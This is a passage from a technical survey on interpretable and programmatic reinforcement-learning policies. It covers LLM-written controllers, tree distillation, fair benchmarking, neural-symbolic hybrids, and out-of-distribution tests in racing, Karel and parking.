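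The poker program with the highest average return shows how one formula can produce opposite behaviour. It estimates the value of a raise as

$$p \times \text{pot} + (1-p)\times(q \times \text{pot after a call} - \text{stake})$$

where *p* is how often this opponent has folded in such a position and *q* is the chance of winning if both players show their cards. Suppose the pot is 4, a raise costs 4 and *q* is 0.3. If the opponent folds half the time, raising is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 12 − 4) = 1.8. Staying in without a raise is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the program bluffs. Against an opponent that never folds, the same raise is worth −0.4, so it stops bluffing.

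*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to 16 one-player text games, such as 2048 and Blackjack. It kept a tree of program versions and usually revised the promising ones. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 plus half its reward, so learning the rules was enough to raise its score. The final programs, written by the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.870, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.844 when it chose every move itself at a high reasoning setting. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 in three games, worse in five and the same in eight, so their higher average comes from larger margins in fewer games. They were compared with language models, not with neural policies trained by reinforcement learning.

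### How much the model knew beforehand

Counting only interactions with the environment leaves out most of what a language model learned from. A PPO network starts from random weights, but a language model has probably been trained on the documentation of Pong, MiniGrid and MuJoCo, and on many solutions to them. PromptPO once reproduced a maze's published map from memory, and the researchers then drew a new one.

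Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill reply that the comparison is unequal on purpose, because they want to know how much experience pretraining can replace and a practitioner is free to use a pretrained model. That is a fair answer for someone who needs a controller. The evidence that the method works on unfamiliar tasks is the new maze and the three random grids that PromptPO solved. In the grids, the model seems to have relied on knowledge of good planning algorithms, which would carry over to other new tasks of that kind.

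Hennes and colleagues concede that their model was trained on text about rock-paper-scissors but argue that it has to respond to a new mixture of opponents each time. In an experiment that supports their argument, the model's programs still earned 135.3 on average without any information about the opponents, but their worst loss rose to 614.2. General knowledge was enough to beat weak programs, while the information in the prompt limited losses to strong ones.

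Zhang and colleagues defend giving the agent source code on the grounds that it is often available, as in simulators and other software systems, and that the finished policy gets no hidden information when it acts. Their stronger evidence is a comparison in which the agent beat 15 of 16 baselines even without the code. But the environments are public, so GPT-6 Astra may have memorized parts of the withheld code. A fairer test would use an environment written after the model was trained. For a patient or a physical robot, there is no source code to read, and a policy written for a simulator inherits the simulator's errors.

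Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs structured observations and does not learn from pixels. Their figure of 11.4 microseconds per action covers only running the program on a finished list of objects. The other methods also need inputs with names or a format that the language model can interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill expect PromptPO to do poorly if the reward function is a neural network, because the language model could not read what it is supposed to maximise.

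### How long the programs are, and who has read them

The Pong program has fewer than 30 lines, and a programmer can read it in a minute. The Flappy Bird program has about 70 lines. The winning rock-paper-scissors program has about 340 lines and the poker program about 410, comments included.

A program can be hard to follow for reasons other than its length. The rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and gives each a vote equal to the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score gets 32 times the weight. Each part is clear, but the next throw depends on counts gathered over the whole match, and nobody could compute it by hand after 500 rounds. In Lipton's terms, the program is decomposable but not simulatable. The HalfCheetah controller, by contrast, is incomplete as published, because Ahmed and colleagues print its 14 terms but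 not the 84 fitted weights a reader would need to compute any torque.

Some conditions in the *StarCraft* code are hard to understand without an explanation. One rule applies only if the observation has 136 numbers, which is how the program identifies the map. Another bends the Stalkers' retreat in a fixed direction during the first 25 steps.

The language model also writes comments that help explain the code, but these can be wrong, so someone who reads only the comments may misunderstand the policy. The poker program's introduction describes a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. According to a comment in the Pong program, the policy holds the centre position when there is no ball, but the code does nothing in that case.

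Hennes and colleagues call their policies interpretable based on their own reading, and Ahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also explain selected programs themselves. People who know the method and the task can understand a program more easily than other readers. A 400-line program needs a separate test of whether the people who will have to approve it can understand it.

Some of the program's length is easy to remove. In the Flappy Bird program, the bird does the same thing whether the answer to three of the tests is yes or no. Such padding lowered the readability score that Bashir and colleagues proposed. A user can ask the model for a shorter version, and a quick check is to run both versions on the same recorded observations and compare every action.

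## Measuring the loss in performance

In two experiments on half-cheetah, the two-legged running robot in the MuJoCo simulator, trees lost very different shares of their neural teachers' return. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a tree that scored 4,014, while its teacher scored 4,189, a loss of 4%. In 2026, Ringer and Tokic extracted a tree that scored 5,023, while its teacher scored 8,898, a loss of 44%. The second tree still scored higher than the first and was much smaller, with at most 2,047 nodes (1,024 of them leaves) compared with 9,757.

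The percentage loss rose because the teacher was better. Bastani and colleagues trained their teacher with PPO, while Ringer and Tokic used one trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a later method for continuous actions. A percentage loss therefore applies only to the two policies being compared, and a weak teacher makes it look small. A useful report gives both policies' raw scores and the best score any network has reached on the task.

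### Setting up a fair comparison

The network and the readable policy should have the same inputs. If a network plays an Atari game from the screen and a tree plays it from a list of objects, their scores don't show how much of the gap is due to the tree.

Both policies should also play the same episodes. Lunar lander, for example, starts each episode with a random push. Suppose each policy's return has a standard deviation of 100 points and each plays 100 episodes. If they play different episodes, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 14 points. If both face the same 100 starts and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

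Testing a policy on more episodes doesn't show how much its performance depends on luck in training. Measuring that requires several training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator). In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple policies for the walking robot Walker2d from 100 seeds, and only about 20 runs succeeded. At that rate, an experiment with three seeds has about a 51% chance of producing no successful runs.

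In their 2025 experiments, Kohler and colleagues guarded against lucky winners by running the best student of each type for 100 new episodes.

To average over tasks, they put every score on a common scale:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{R_{\text{student}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Returns can be scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Dividing the student's return by the expert's can mislead when returns are negative. In acrobot, Ringer and Tokic's tree had a return of −86 and its expert had −84. Dividing gives 1.02, although the tree did worse. If a random policy's return is −500, the tree's scaled score is 0.995.

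Kohler and colleagues then took the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. A single outlier can't distort this mean, but a method that fails completely in a fifth of its runs can still look flawless, so the share of failed runs should appear alongside the mean.

Many papers also report whether a policy "solved" the task, which depends on the score threshold they choose. Ringer and Tokic's tree for Walker2d scored 1,815, which passes their own threshold of 1,500 but not the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues use. For another robot, Hopper, Kohler and colleagues lowered the usual threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the available neural experts scored 2,200.

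Easy tasks can hide differences between policies. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), two neural policies averaged rewards of 1,000 and 998 on a task where both reached the maximum, and 1,000 trials were not enough to tell them apart. Cart-pole is also easy, so equal scores on it are weak evidence that two policies perform equally well.

Return can also fail to capture behavior that matters in practice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) extracts a tree for balancing a pole on a cart with continuous forces. The tree keeps the pole up, but it switches rapidly between extreme forces where its teacher makes fine adjustments. The task rewards each step without a fall, so the return doesn't reflect this chattering, which could wear out a real motor. For a physical machine, the comparison should include the size and smoothness of the forces.

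Finally, testing a single tree size doesn't show how return changes with size. Ringer and Tokic plotted return against the number of leaves as they pruned, and in most tasks return fell sharply past a certain point. Their cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six without losing performance, so its score at the starting limit of 1,024 leaves is little help in judging how small a good tree can be. Someone choosing a policy needs to know at what size the sharp fall begins and whether people can read a tree of that size.

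### Results on control tasks and Atari games

Ringer and Tokic compared trees of at most 1,024 leaves with their teachers before pruning. The ± figures show the spread:

| Task | Tree | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −86 ± 44 | −84 ± 25 |
| Mountain car | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| Lunar lander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
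| Walker2d | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The trees nearly match their teachers on the simple tasks and on Swimmer, which has two joints to control, but not on Half-cheetah and Walker2d, which have six each. A tree limited to 1,024 leaves, each with one fixed set of torques, can produce at most that many combinations of the six torques, which may be too few for a good gait. Ringer and Tokic also suspect that the limit on leaves causes the loss. The Walker2d tree's scores also vary widely, so its average of 1,815 may combine long walks with early falls.

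On lunar lander, the tree did better than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. But the teacher's score of 149 was poor, since 200 counts as solving the task. Other networks trained with PPO have averaged 245, which the tree did not beat.

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They took trained networks from a public collection and fitted 15 types of student policy to imitate them: linear policies, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small network. They repeated this with different imitation methods and amounts of data, producing about 35,000 students for classic control, 5,000 for MuJoCo and 400 for Atari games with object-level input.

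The students reliably matched their teachers only on classic control. Small networks did best on those tasks, while trees did best on Atari. The best compromise between return and simplicity was a small network for lunar lander and a tree for Pong. Because the best type of policy varied by task, a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

None of the students solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs and 18 actions in which a submarine has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for oxygen. Kohler and colleagues take this failure as evidence that interpretable policies are hard to find when there are many inputs. However, their largest trees had 128 nodes, and VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 in Pong with only seven inputs. The 400 Atari students were also spread over four games, so only some of them were trained on Seaquest. The experiment therefore shows that small students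 extracted in this way fail at Seaquest, but a larger tree or another kind of readable policy might succeed.

Some evidence suggests that other kinds do. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for several symbolic systems. Two of them, SCoBots and INSIGHT, scored 2,411 and 2,666 on Seaquest, above the threshold of 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues used. INSIGHT's policy consists of equations fitted to a network.

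### Finding the cause of a loss

A readable policy can do worse than a neural policy because its inputs lack something the task requires, because its training method misses good policies, or because the class of policies being searched is too small to contain a good one. These causes have different remedies, so each is worth testing for.

The inputs can be tested by training a large network on exactly those the readable policy receives. The inputs are sufficient if the network does well, but if it also does badly, they are probably the problem, and a bigger tree won't help. The Seaquest experiment didn't include this test. Small networks given the same object list also failed, but they had at most 16 units per layer and may have been too small.

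Testing the effect of the training method requires keeping the inputs, policy type and policy size fixed while changing how the policy is trained. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) provides such a comparison. Its method, DTSemNet, writes an oblique tree as a neural network that gives the same output as the tree for every input. Each adjustable weight in the network is a weight in the tree. PPO can therefore train the tree directly on tasks with discrete actions, without hardening a soft tree afterwards or using a substitute gradient.

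They compared it with other methods on lunar lander, using trees of depth five, which have at most 32 leaves:

| Method | Tests in the tree | Return |
|---|---|---|
| DTSemNet | Weighted sums | 252.5 |
| DGT, which uses a substitute gradient | Weighted sums | 183.6 |
| VIPER | Single observations | 86.7 |
| ICCT, which uses a substitute gradient | Single observations | −85.0 |
| Neural network | None | 245.0 |

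The network's score shows that the eight inputs are sufficient. DTSemNet and DGT train the same kind of tree at the same depth, so the 69-point gap between them comes from training. Someone who had tried only DGT might have concluded that a 32-leaf oblique tree can't land the craft well.

One can test whether a policy class is too small by enlarging it and keeping everything else the same. VIPER did about as well as DTSemNet once its trees had more than 1,300 leaves, so the low score of its 32-leaf trees is at least partly due to their size. This doesn't prove that every 32-leaf tree with single-observation tests is bad, since a better method might find a good one. Ruling that out requires an upper bound on what the class can achieve, which exact solvers can compute only for small tasks with a complete model. For such models, *dtControl2+ε* (2026) offers another way to trade return for size,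 in which the user accepts a limited loss, ε, to get a smaller tree, and the tool checks the result automatically.

Trees large enough to perform well may still be hard to read. DTSemNet's lunar-lander tree has up to 31 tests, each with eight weights and a constant, for a total of up to 279 numbers. For the two-legged walker in Box2D, Panda and colleagues use trees of depth seven, in which each leaf has a linear formula for each of the four joints. These trees scored 325, compared with 315 for a network, but a full tree contains nearly 16,000 numbers. The networks in these comparisons had about as many adjustable numbers as the trees, so the results don't show that trees can match much larger networks.

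### The argument that nothing has to be lost

Some researchers argue that a simple policy can do as well as a neural network if the search is good enough. Mania and colleagues tested this on MuJoCo with linear policies, which compute each torque as a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. Half-cheetah has 17 readings and six torques, so its linear policy has 102 weights.

They find the weights by augmented random search, the method that *Code to Control* later used to fit its controllers:

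1. Start with a table of weights *W* in which every entry is zero.
2. Draw a batch of random tables δ of the same shape. For each one, run the robot once with *W* + νδ and once with *W* − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. Keep the *b* tables for which the better of the two runs earned the most.
4. Update the weights and repeat from step 2:

$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\big)\,\delta_k$$

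Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the returns of the two runs, α sets the step size, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update. Without σ_R, the steps would become very large on tasks such as the humanoid, because late in training a small change to the weights can make the robot fall and lose thousands of points. Without rescaling the inputs, which *Code to Control* also does, the search found no linear policy for the humanoid.

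The returns below compare the linear policies with SAC and with TRPO, an older policy-gradient method:

| Task | Linear policy | SAC | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | about 3,000 | about 1,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | about 3,500 | about 800 |
| Ant | 2,072 | about 2,500 | about 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 | about 1,800 |

These are the best averages reached during training. Mania and colleagues tuned their method on the same three seeds they report and read the other methods' scores from published graphs. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap on half-cheetah is large. A linear policy does at least as well as TRPO there but earns less than half of SAC's return.

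The linear policies also help explain the trees' losses. On half-cheetah, a linear policy with 102 weights earned almost exactly as much reward as Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf tree. On Walker2d, a linear policy earned more than twice as much as their tree and slightly more than the tree's neural teacher. The comparison is only approximate because the versions of the simulated tasks differ, but it suggests that trees with fixed actions at their leaves are poorly suited to these robots and that another simple class of policy would lose less performance.

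The reward for not falling let some of the *Code to Control* robots score well while barely moving. For the humanoid, this reward is 5 points per step. Mania and colleagues removed it during training because it led to policies that only stood still. They found linear policies for the humanoid that scored over 11,500 when the bonus was added back, the highest published score at the time.

These experiments show that some standard benchmarks can be solved without a neural network, or at least without the networks of 2018. The policies are still hard to read, because each torque depends on all the sensor readings at once, and nobody can tell from 102 weights how the robot runs.

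The other main argument is mathematical. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* considers an agent that moves one step at a time along a grid with *k* box-shaped obstacles in *d* dimensions. It proves that some optimal policy is an oblique tree of depth

$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

In two dimensions, the depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

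The proof extends every obstacle's edges into lines across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the free space into rectangles. Within a rectangle, the agent can make its horizontal and vertical moves in any order without changing the length of its route. Some shortest route therefore goes first to a corner of the agent's rectangle and then from one crossing of lines to the next. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can compute the distance from every crossing to the goal.

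The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by binary search over the possible lines. It then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the four corners. Inside a rectangle, these distances are weighted sums of the agent's coordinates, so an oblique test can compare them.

With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about 16 comparisons and choosing a corner takes three more, so a person could work out where to go with about 19. But the lines create up to 40,804 rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for almost all of them. The theorem limits the work needed for one decision, but not the length of the policy. Kohler and colleagues object that the paper infers interpretability from the use of a tree without measuring how interpretable the tree is.

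The theorem also depends on special features of mazes. The map must be known, and a new map needs a new tree. The only randomness it allows is a fixed chance that the agent stays where it is, so it doesn't cover the frozen lake, where the agent can slip sideways. The term 2^*d* grows from 4 in two dimensions to 1,024 in ten. The paper leaves other kinds of noise, and tasks other than mazes, as open problems. The theorem disproves the claim that readable policies always have lower return, but it doesn't predict how large the loss will be in Seaquest or on a walking robot.

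### Hybrids that keep a network

When no readable policy does well enough, another option is to let a network handle part of the task. BlendRL, the system of Shindo and colleagues, combines a network that sees the screen with a set of logical rules that use object-level input. In *Seaquest*, one rule says to move left if a visible diver is on the left. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the rules, and training adjusts their weights together with the network. The probabilities of the actions are

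$$\pi(s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{network}}(s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{rules}}(s)$$

where β, between 0 and 1, is the network's share of control. A second set of rules determines β from the situation. The network gets most of the control when an enemy is near, and the rules get more when nothing is nearby.

The table compares BlendRL with its parts and with a human player:

| Game | Rules alone | PPO network alone | BlendRL | Human |
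|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 64 | 837 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Kangaroo | 3,058 | 790 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Donkey Kong | 122 | 2,080 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

On Seaquest, the rules alone scored 64, worse than random play, which scores about 216. Shindo and colleagues had deliberately left shooting out of the description they gave GPT-4o, to test whether the network could make up for missing knowledge. The score is therefore little evidence of how well complete rules would do. BlendRL both shoots and surfaces for oxygen, while the PPO network learned to shoot but never surfaced, because surfacing without a diver costs points.

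The comparison is also unequal because BlendRL has the screen, the object list and the language model's knowledge of the game, while the PPO network has only the screen. Testing a network that also receives the object list would show how much of the gain comes from the rules. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the listed settings also repeat the first stage of the game, and in Kangaroo they remove the falling coconuts. The human scores may come from the standard games, so BlendRL's apparent lead over human players in Kangaroo is doubtful.

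Using readable rules to share control did not reduce the return. When Shindo and colleagues replaced these rules with a network, the return fell by about half in both games they tested. But the rules need accurate information about objects. When the researchers hid some objects at random, performance dropped substantially, partly because the system could keep acting by rules while an unseen enemy was close.

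BlendRL is hardest to interpret in dangerous situations, because it hands those to the network. A reader can see that the network takes over near a shark but not what it will do next. Shindo and colleagues add maps of the pixels that influenced the network, which can show that it responded to the shark but not which action it will take. In the trained Seaquest agent, a nearby enemy has a weight of 0.98 toward using the network, while low oxygen has a weight of only 0.02 toward using the rules. If the submarine runs low on oxygen with a shark close by, the network will mostly determine whether it surfaces, even though the written rules call for surfacing.

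## Testing whether the policy works in new conditions

Most of the returns compared so far were measured in the same conditions the policies were trained in. In use, a racing policy may be run on a track with sharper bends, or a maze policy in a larger maze. An out-of-distribution test measures how well a policy performs in such conditions without further training. From 2018 on, several papers reported that programs pass these tests where neural policies fail. If that were generally true, it would be a reason to use a program even when nobody will read it.

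### The original evidence

In 2018, Verma and colleagues took their racing programs, and the neural policies that had served as teachers, to tracks that neither had driven in training:

| Training track | New track | Program's lap time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1:40.57 | crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:51.59 | crashed after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:16.68 | crashed after 1,688 m |
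| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:19.77 | crashed after 3,232 m |

The programs also steered more gently. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch, which they think keeps the policy from fitting one track too closely.

Another test randomly blocked the sensors for engine speed and track position. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21 metres. The acceleration program printed in the paper uses only these two of the 29 sensors, so the test was not chosen to favour it.

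The 2019 experiments with PROPEL were larger. Verma and colleagues trained policies on five tracks and tested each on the other four, giving 20 pairs of tracks, with 25 training runs per policy. If a pair counts as passed when no more than half of the runs crashed, the programs passed 10, PROPEL's regression trees 5 and the networks 2. However, most of the networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2 also crashed on those tracks, so their failures elsewhere, in 8 of the 20 pairs, show that they had not learned to drive rather than that they failed to generalise. In the other 12 pairs, the programs passed 5, the trees 3 and the networks 2.

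### Racing with a more cautious reward

The networks had been faster than the programs on the training tracks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri, Zilles and Lelis, in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), suspected that this was why they crashed. A car that has learned to go flat out on gentle bends will leave the road at a sharp one, whatever kind of policy is driving. They tested this by changing the reward, which at each step is

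$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where *V* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5.

Speed multiplies all three terms, so driving faster raises the reward only while β cos θ is larger than |sin θ| + |*d*|. For a car on the centre line, this holds at angles below 45 degrees with β = 1, but only below about 27 degrees with the more cautious β = 0.5.

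The results, with average lap times in minutes and seconds, were:

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | all 4 |
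| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | all 4 |

The four networks that learned Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks and still generalised, but four is a small sample. If only half of such networks could handle a new track, all four would still succeed one time in 16. Also, 28 of the 45 networks never learned their own training track. Leaving them out is fair because a practitioner can discard them without testing them on a new track, but training the extra networks takes time.

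The lap times from 2019 also fit the explanation. Dividing each track's length by the programs' median lap time gives their average speed in training:

| Training track | Average speed of PROPEL's programs | New tracks passed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 34 m/s | 1 |
| E-Road | 27 m/s | 1 |
| Ruudskogen | 26 m/s | 2 |
| Aalborg | 18 m/s | 3 |
| Alpine 2 | 15 m/s | 3 |

Programs that drove more slowly in training could handle more new tracks. This is only suggestive, because the slow tracks are also the difficult ones, and programs trained there had more practice with bends. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs found by NDPS and PROPEL would not generalise if they were as fast as the networks. Nobody has tested this by searching for faster programs. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat the test with blocked sensors, so the programs' advantage in that test still stands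 against networks trained with the original reward.

### Karel with a narrower view

Trivedi and colleagues used LEAPS to find programs for the Karel tasks on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares, then tested them on larger grids of 100 by 100. On StairClimber and Maze, the programs kept their perfect score of 1.00, while no neural network or VIPER tree scored above 0.10.

Two of the neural results are weaker evidence of poor generalization than they seem. One network took the whole grid as input and could not accept a larger one, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the large grid. Its score of zero therefore shows a failure to learn on that grid. The other was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and its inputs were the results of the same yes-or-no tests the programs used. It had barely learned StairClimber on the small grid, so it had almost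 no skill to transfer.

Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a plain one that has 32 hidden units. It receives the programs' tests and its own last action. The last action matters because the tests can give identical answers when the agent is climbing a staircase and when it is descending. The scores on the small and large grids were:

| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Plain network with last action |
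|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The plain network did at least as well as the programs on every task, and the programs lost most of their score on TopOff and all of it on Harvester.

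The small number of possible inputs helps explain the plain network's success. One of Karel's five tests is the opposite of another, so there are only 16 combinations of answers. With five possible last actions, the network can receive only 80 different inputs after its first step, however large the grid is. A bigger grid produces longer sequences of familiar inputs but no new ones. In a maze of any size, for example, the agent can keep following the wall on its right. A table with 80 rows could describe the network's whole behaviour, which makes it nearly a readable policy.

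On Harvester, no method transferred to the large grid, which may be partly because of the step limit. Rajabpour and colleagues stopped episodes after 10,000 steps, but collecting every marker on a 100 by 100 grid takes nearly 20,000 actions, one move and one pick-up for each square. The limit would reduce the best possible score to about 0.5, which is still far above 0.04.

Tuning may explain some of the difference between the two networks. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for the plain network, but took the recurrent network's scores from the 2021 paper without retuning it. They chose among the combinations by return on the small grids, so the large grids remained a fair test.

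### Parking in tighter spaces

Inala and colleagues designed their state machines to repeat a manoeuvre as many times as a new situation requires, an ability they call inductive generalisation. In the parking test, the spaces are 12.0 to 13.5 units long during training and 11.0 to 12.0 units long during testing.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 deep Q-networks and tried each on 100 training cases and 100 test cases:

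| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that solved all training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all test cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in test spaces | 16% | 18% |

Which representation looks better depends on the measure. The networks' success rate fell by 68 percentage points and the state machines' by 10, but a success rate that is already low in training cannot fall far. Average test success is about equal for the two. Two state machines were perfect and no networks were, but this is weak evidence that state machines are more likely to be perfect. If each of the 15 networks also had a one-in-15 chance of being perfect, there would be about a 36% chance that none were.

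The best evidence for the state machines comes from the eight policies that solved every training case, two of them state machines and six of them networks. Both state machines also solved every test case, while none of the networks did. If the type of policy made no difference, the two successes would both be state machines only one time in 28. This comparison involves very few policies and is one of several possible ones, but it bears on whether a user can trust a policy that performed perfectly in training.

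Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the representation. The state machines learned from plans computed with a model of the car's motion, while the networks learned by trial and error. Rajabpour and colleagues had to write a reward for the networks because the original task was not designed for reinforcement learning. They also point out that parking does not require a loop in the policy. The agent already acts repeatedly, so a decision tree that receives the previous action could produce the same back-and-forth movement.

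### Controls for a fair test

These experiments suggest several controls to apply before crediting a program's success to its being a program:

1. Match the inputs, as in any fair comparison, including any record of past actions. In Karel, changing the inputs and the network together was enough to reverse the result.
2. Train the network with more than one reward, and compare policies that behave similarly in training. For racing, that means comparing a program and a network that drive at about the same speed.
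3. Include a small, plain network. Large or recurrent ones can fail because they are hard to train.
4. Report how many training runs learned the original task, and how many of those passed the test. Without the first number, a failure to learn can look like a failure to generalise.
5. Choose all training settings before looking at the test conditions.
6. Count any refitting separately. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted their Flappy Bird controllers to changed physics, that was further training, and a network should get the same opportunity.

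The fifth control is hard to meet when researchers repeat a published experiment. When Rajabpour and colleagues made the reward more cautious, they already knew that the racing networks had crashed on new tracks. A developer preparing for unknown conditions has no such list of failures. A defender of programs could argue that a good DSL supplies the caution and the narrow view from the start, but it does so because people designed it that way, for example by giving Karel five simple tests and using PID controllers in the racing sketch. A fair comparison gives the network the same knowledge, and doing so in racing and Karel largely removed the programs' advantage.

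### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues think the usual tests are too easy to show an advantage for programmatic policies, so they propose a task that requires a data structure neural networks struggle to learn. In their sparse maze, the corridors are two squares wide, so the agent can no longer rely on always having a wall beside it. To find the shortest route, it has to remember where it has been.

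They used FunSearch with Qwen 2.5-Coder, a language model for programming, to write a policy in Python. After 21 rounds of revision, it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works with a queue:

1. Put the starting square in the queue.
2. Take the square at the front of the queue. If it is the goal, return the route that led to it.
3. Add each free neighbouring square that has not yet been in the queue to the back, along with the route to it.
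4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Squares leave the queue in order of their distance from the start, so the first route to reach the goal is a shortest one. The algorithm does not depend on the size of the maze. The program scored 1.00 on both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a recurrent network trained with PPO scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

This comparison lacks several of the controls above. The program reads the complete map of walls and the goal's position from the simulator, and plans its whole route before the first move. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a task in which the agent senses only the squares around it, and the network apparently had no more information than that. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes an agent can "jump around" the maze, because consecutive squares in the queue may be far apart. A program with the map in memory can make these jumps without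 moving the agent, whereas an agent without a map would have to walk from one square to the next.

The network also never learned the small maze, and it scored no lower on the large one, so the experiment shows a failure to learn and does not test generalisation. The network's result is an average over 30 training runs, while FunSearch ran only once. Since many programming courses teach breadth-first search, the language model probably recalled it rather than discovered it.

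A better comparison would either give the network the map or restrict the program to the local tests. In the second case, the program would have to build its own map as the agent moved. It could use a stack, which records the route so far and lets the agent retrace it one square at a time.

The argument behind the example is stronger than the experiment. A queue can grow with the maze, while the recurrent network had a memory of 64 numbers for a maze of any size. Recurrent networks can carry out any computation in theory, but training often fails to make them work like a stack or a queue. A programming language that includes these structures should have an advantage on tasks that need them.

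### The argument in 2026

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 version of their paper, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues turn this into a general account. A type of policy generalises if some policy of that type works in the new conditions (expressivity) and the search can find it (discoverability). They argue that in racing, Karel and parking, the DSLs allow much the same policies as a network does, so neither has an advantage in expressivity, and that the changes to the networks' training made the right policies discoverable.

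In 2020, Inala and colleagues defended state machines on nearly the same grounds. They wrote that state machines include a policy that solves the problem in every environment, and that limited data is enough to identify it. The two groups therefore agree that both conditions matter but disagree about whether neural networks meet the second.

The racing example shows why that condition involves more than the strength of the search. The original networks earned more training reward than the programs, but that reward favoured a fast policy that works on one track over a slower one that works on many. A stronger search would have made this problem worse, and the remedy was to change the reward.

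Other recent work confirms that networks can generalise well when trained for it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports a single neural policy that races 100 vehicles it never drove in training, in the realistic simulator *Gran Turismo 7*. The policy isn't given the vehicle's identity. The same method also worked in MuJoCo tasks with unfamiliar wind. These results are evidence against the idea that networks inherently fail in new conditions, but they don't show whether a program would do better or worse.

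Direct comparisons under equal conditions are still rare. *EliteTable* (2026) searches for policies by revising their source code. It acknowledges that matched comparisons would be needed to judge this method against neural training on its tasks, but it includes none.

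## Proving properties of the policy

A test covers only a sample of the situations a policy may meet, however many new tracks or mazes it includes. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) ran a cart-pole tree of depth ten, which had a near-perfect average return, from 100 million random starting states. From 12 of them, the pole fell or the cart left the track within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a starting state.

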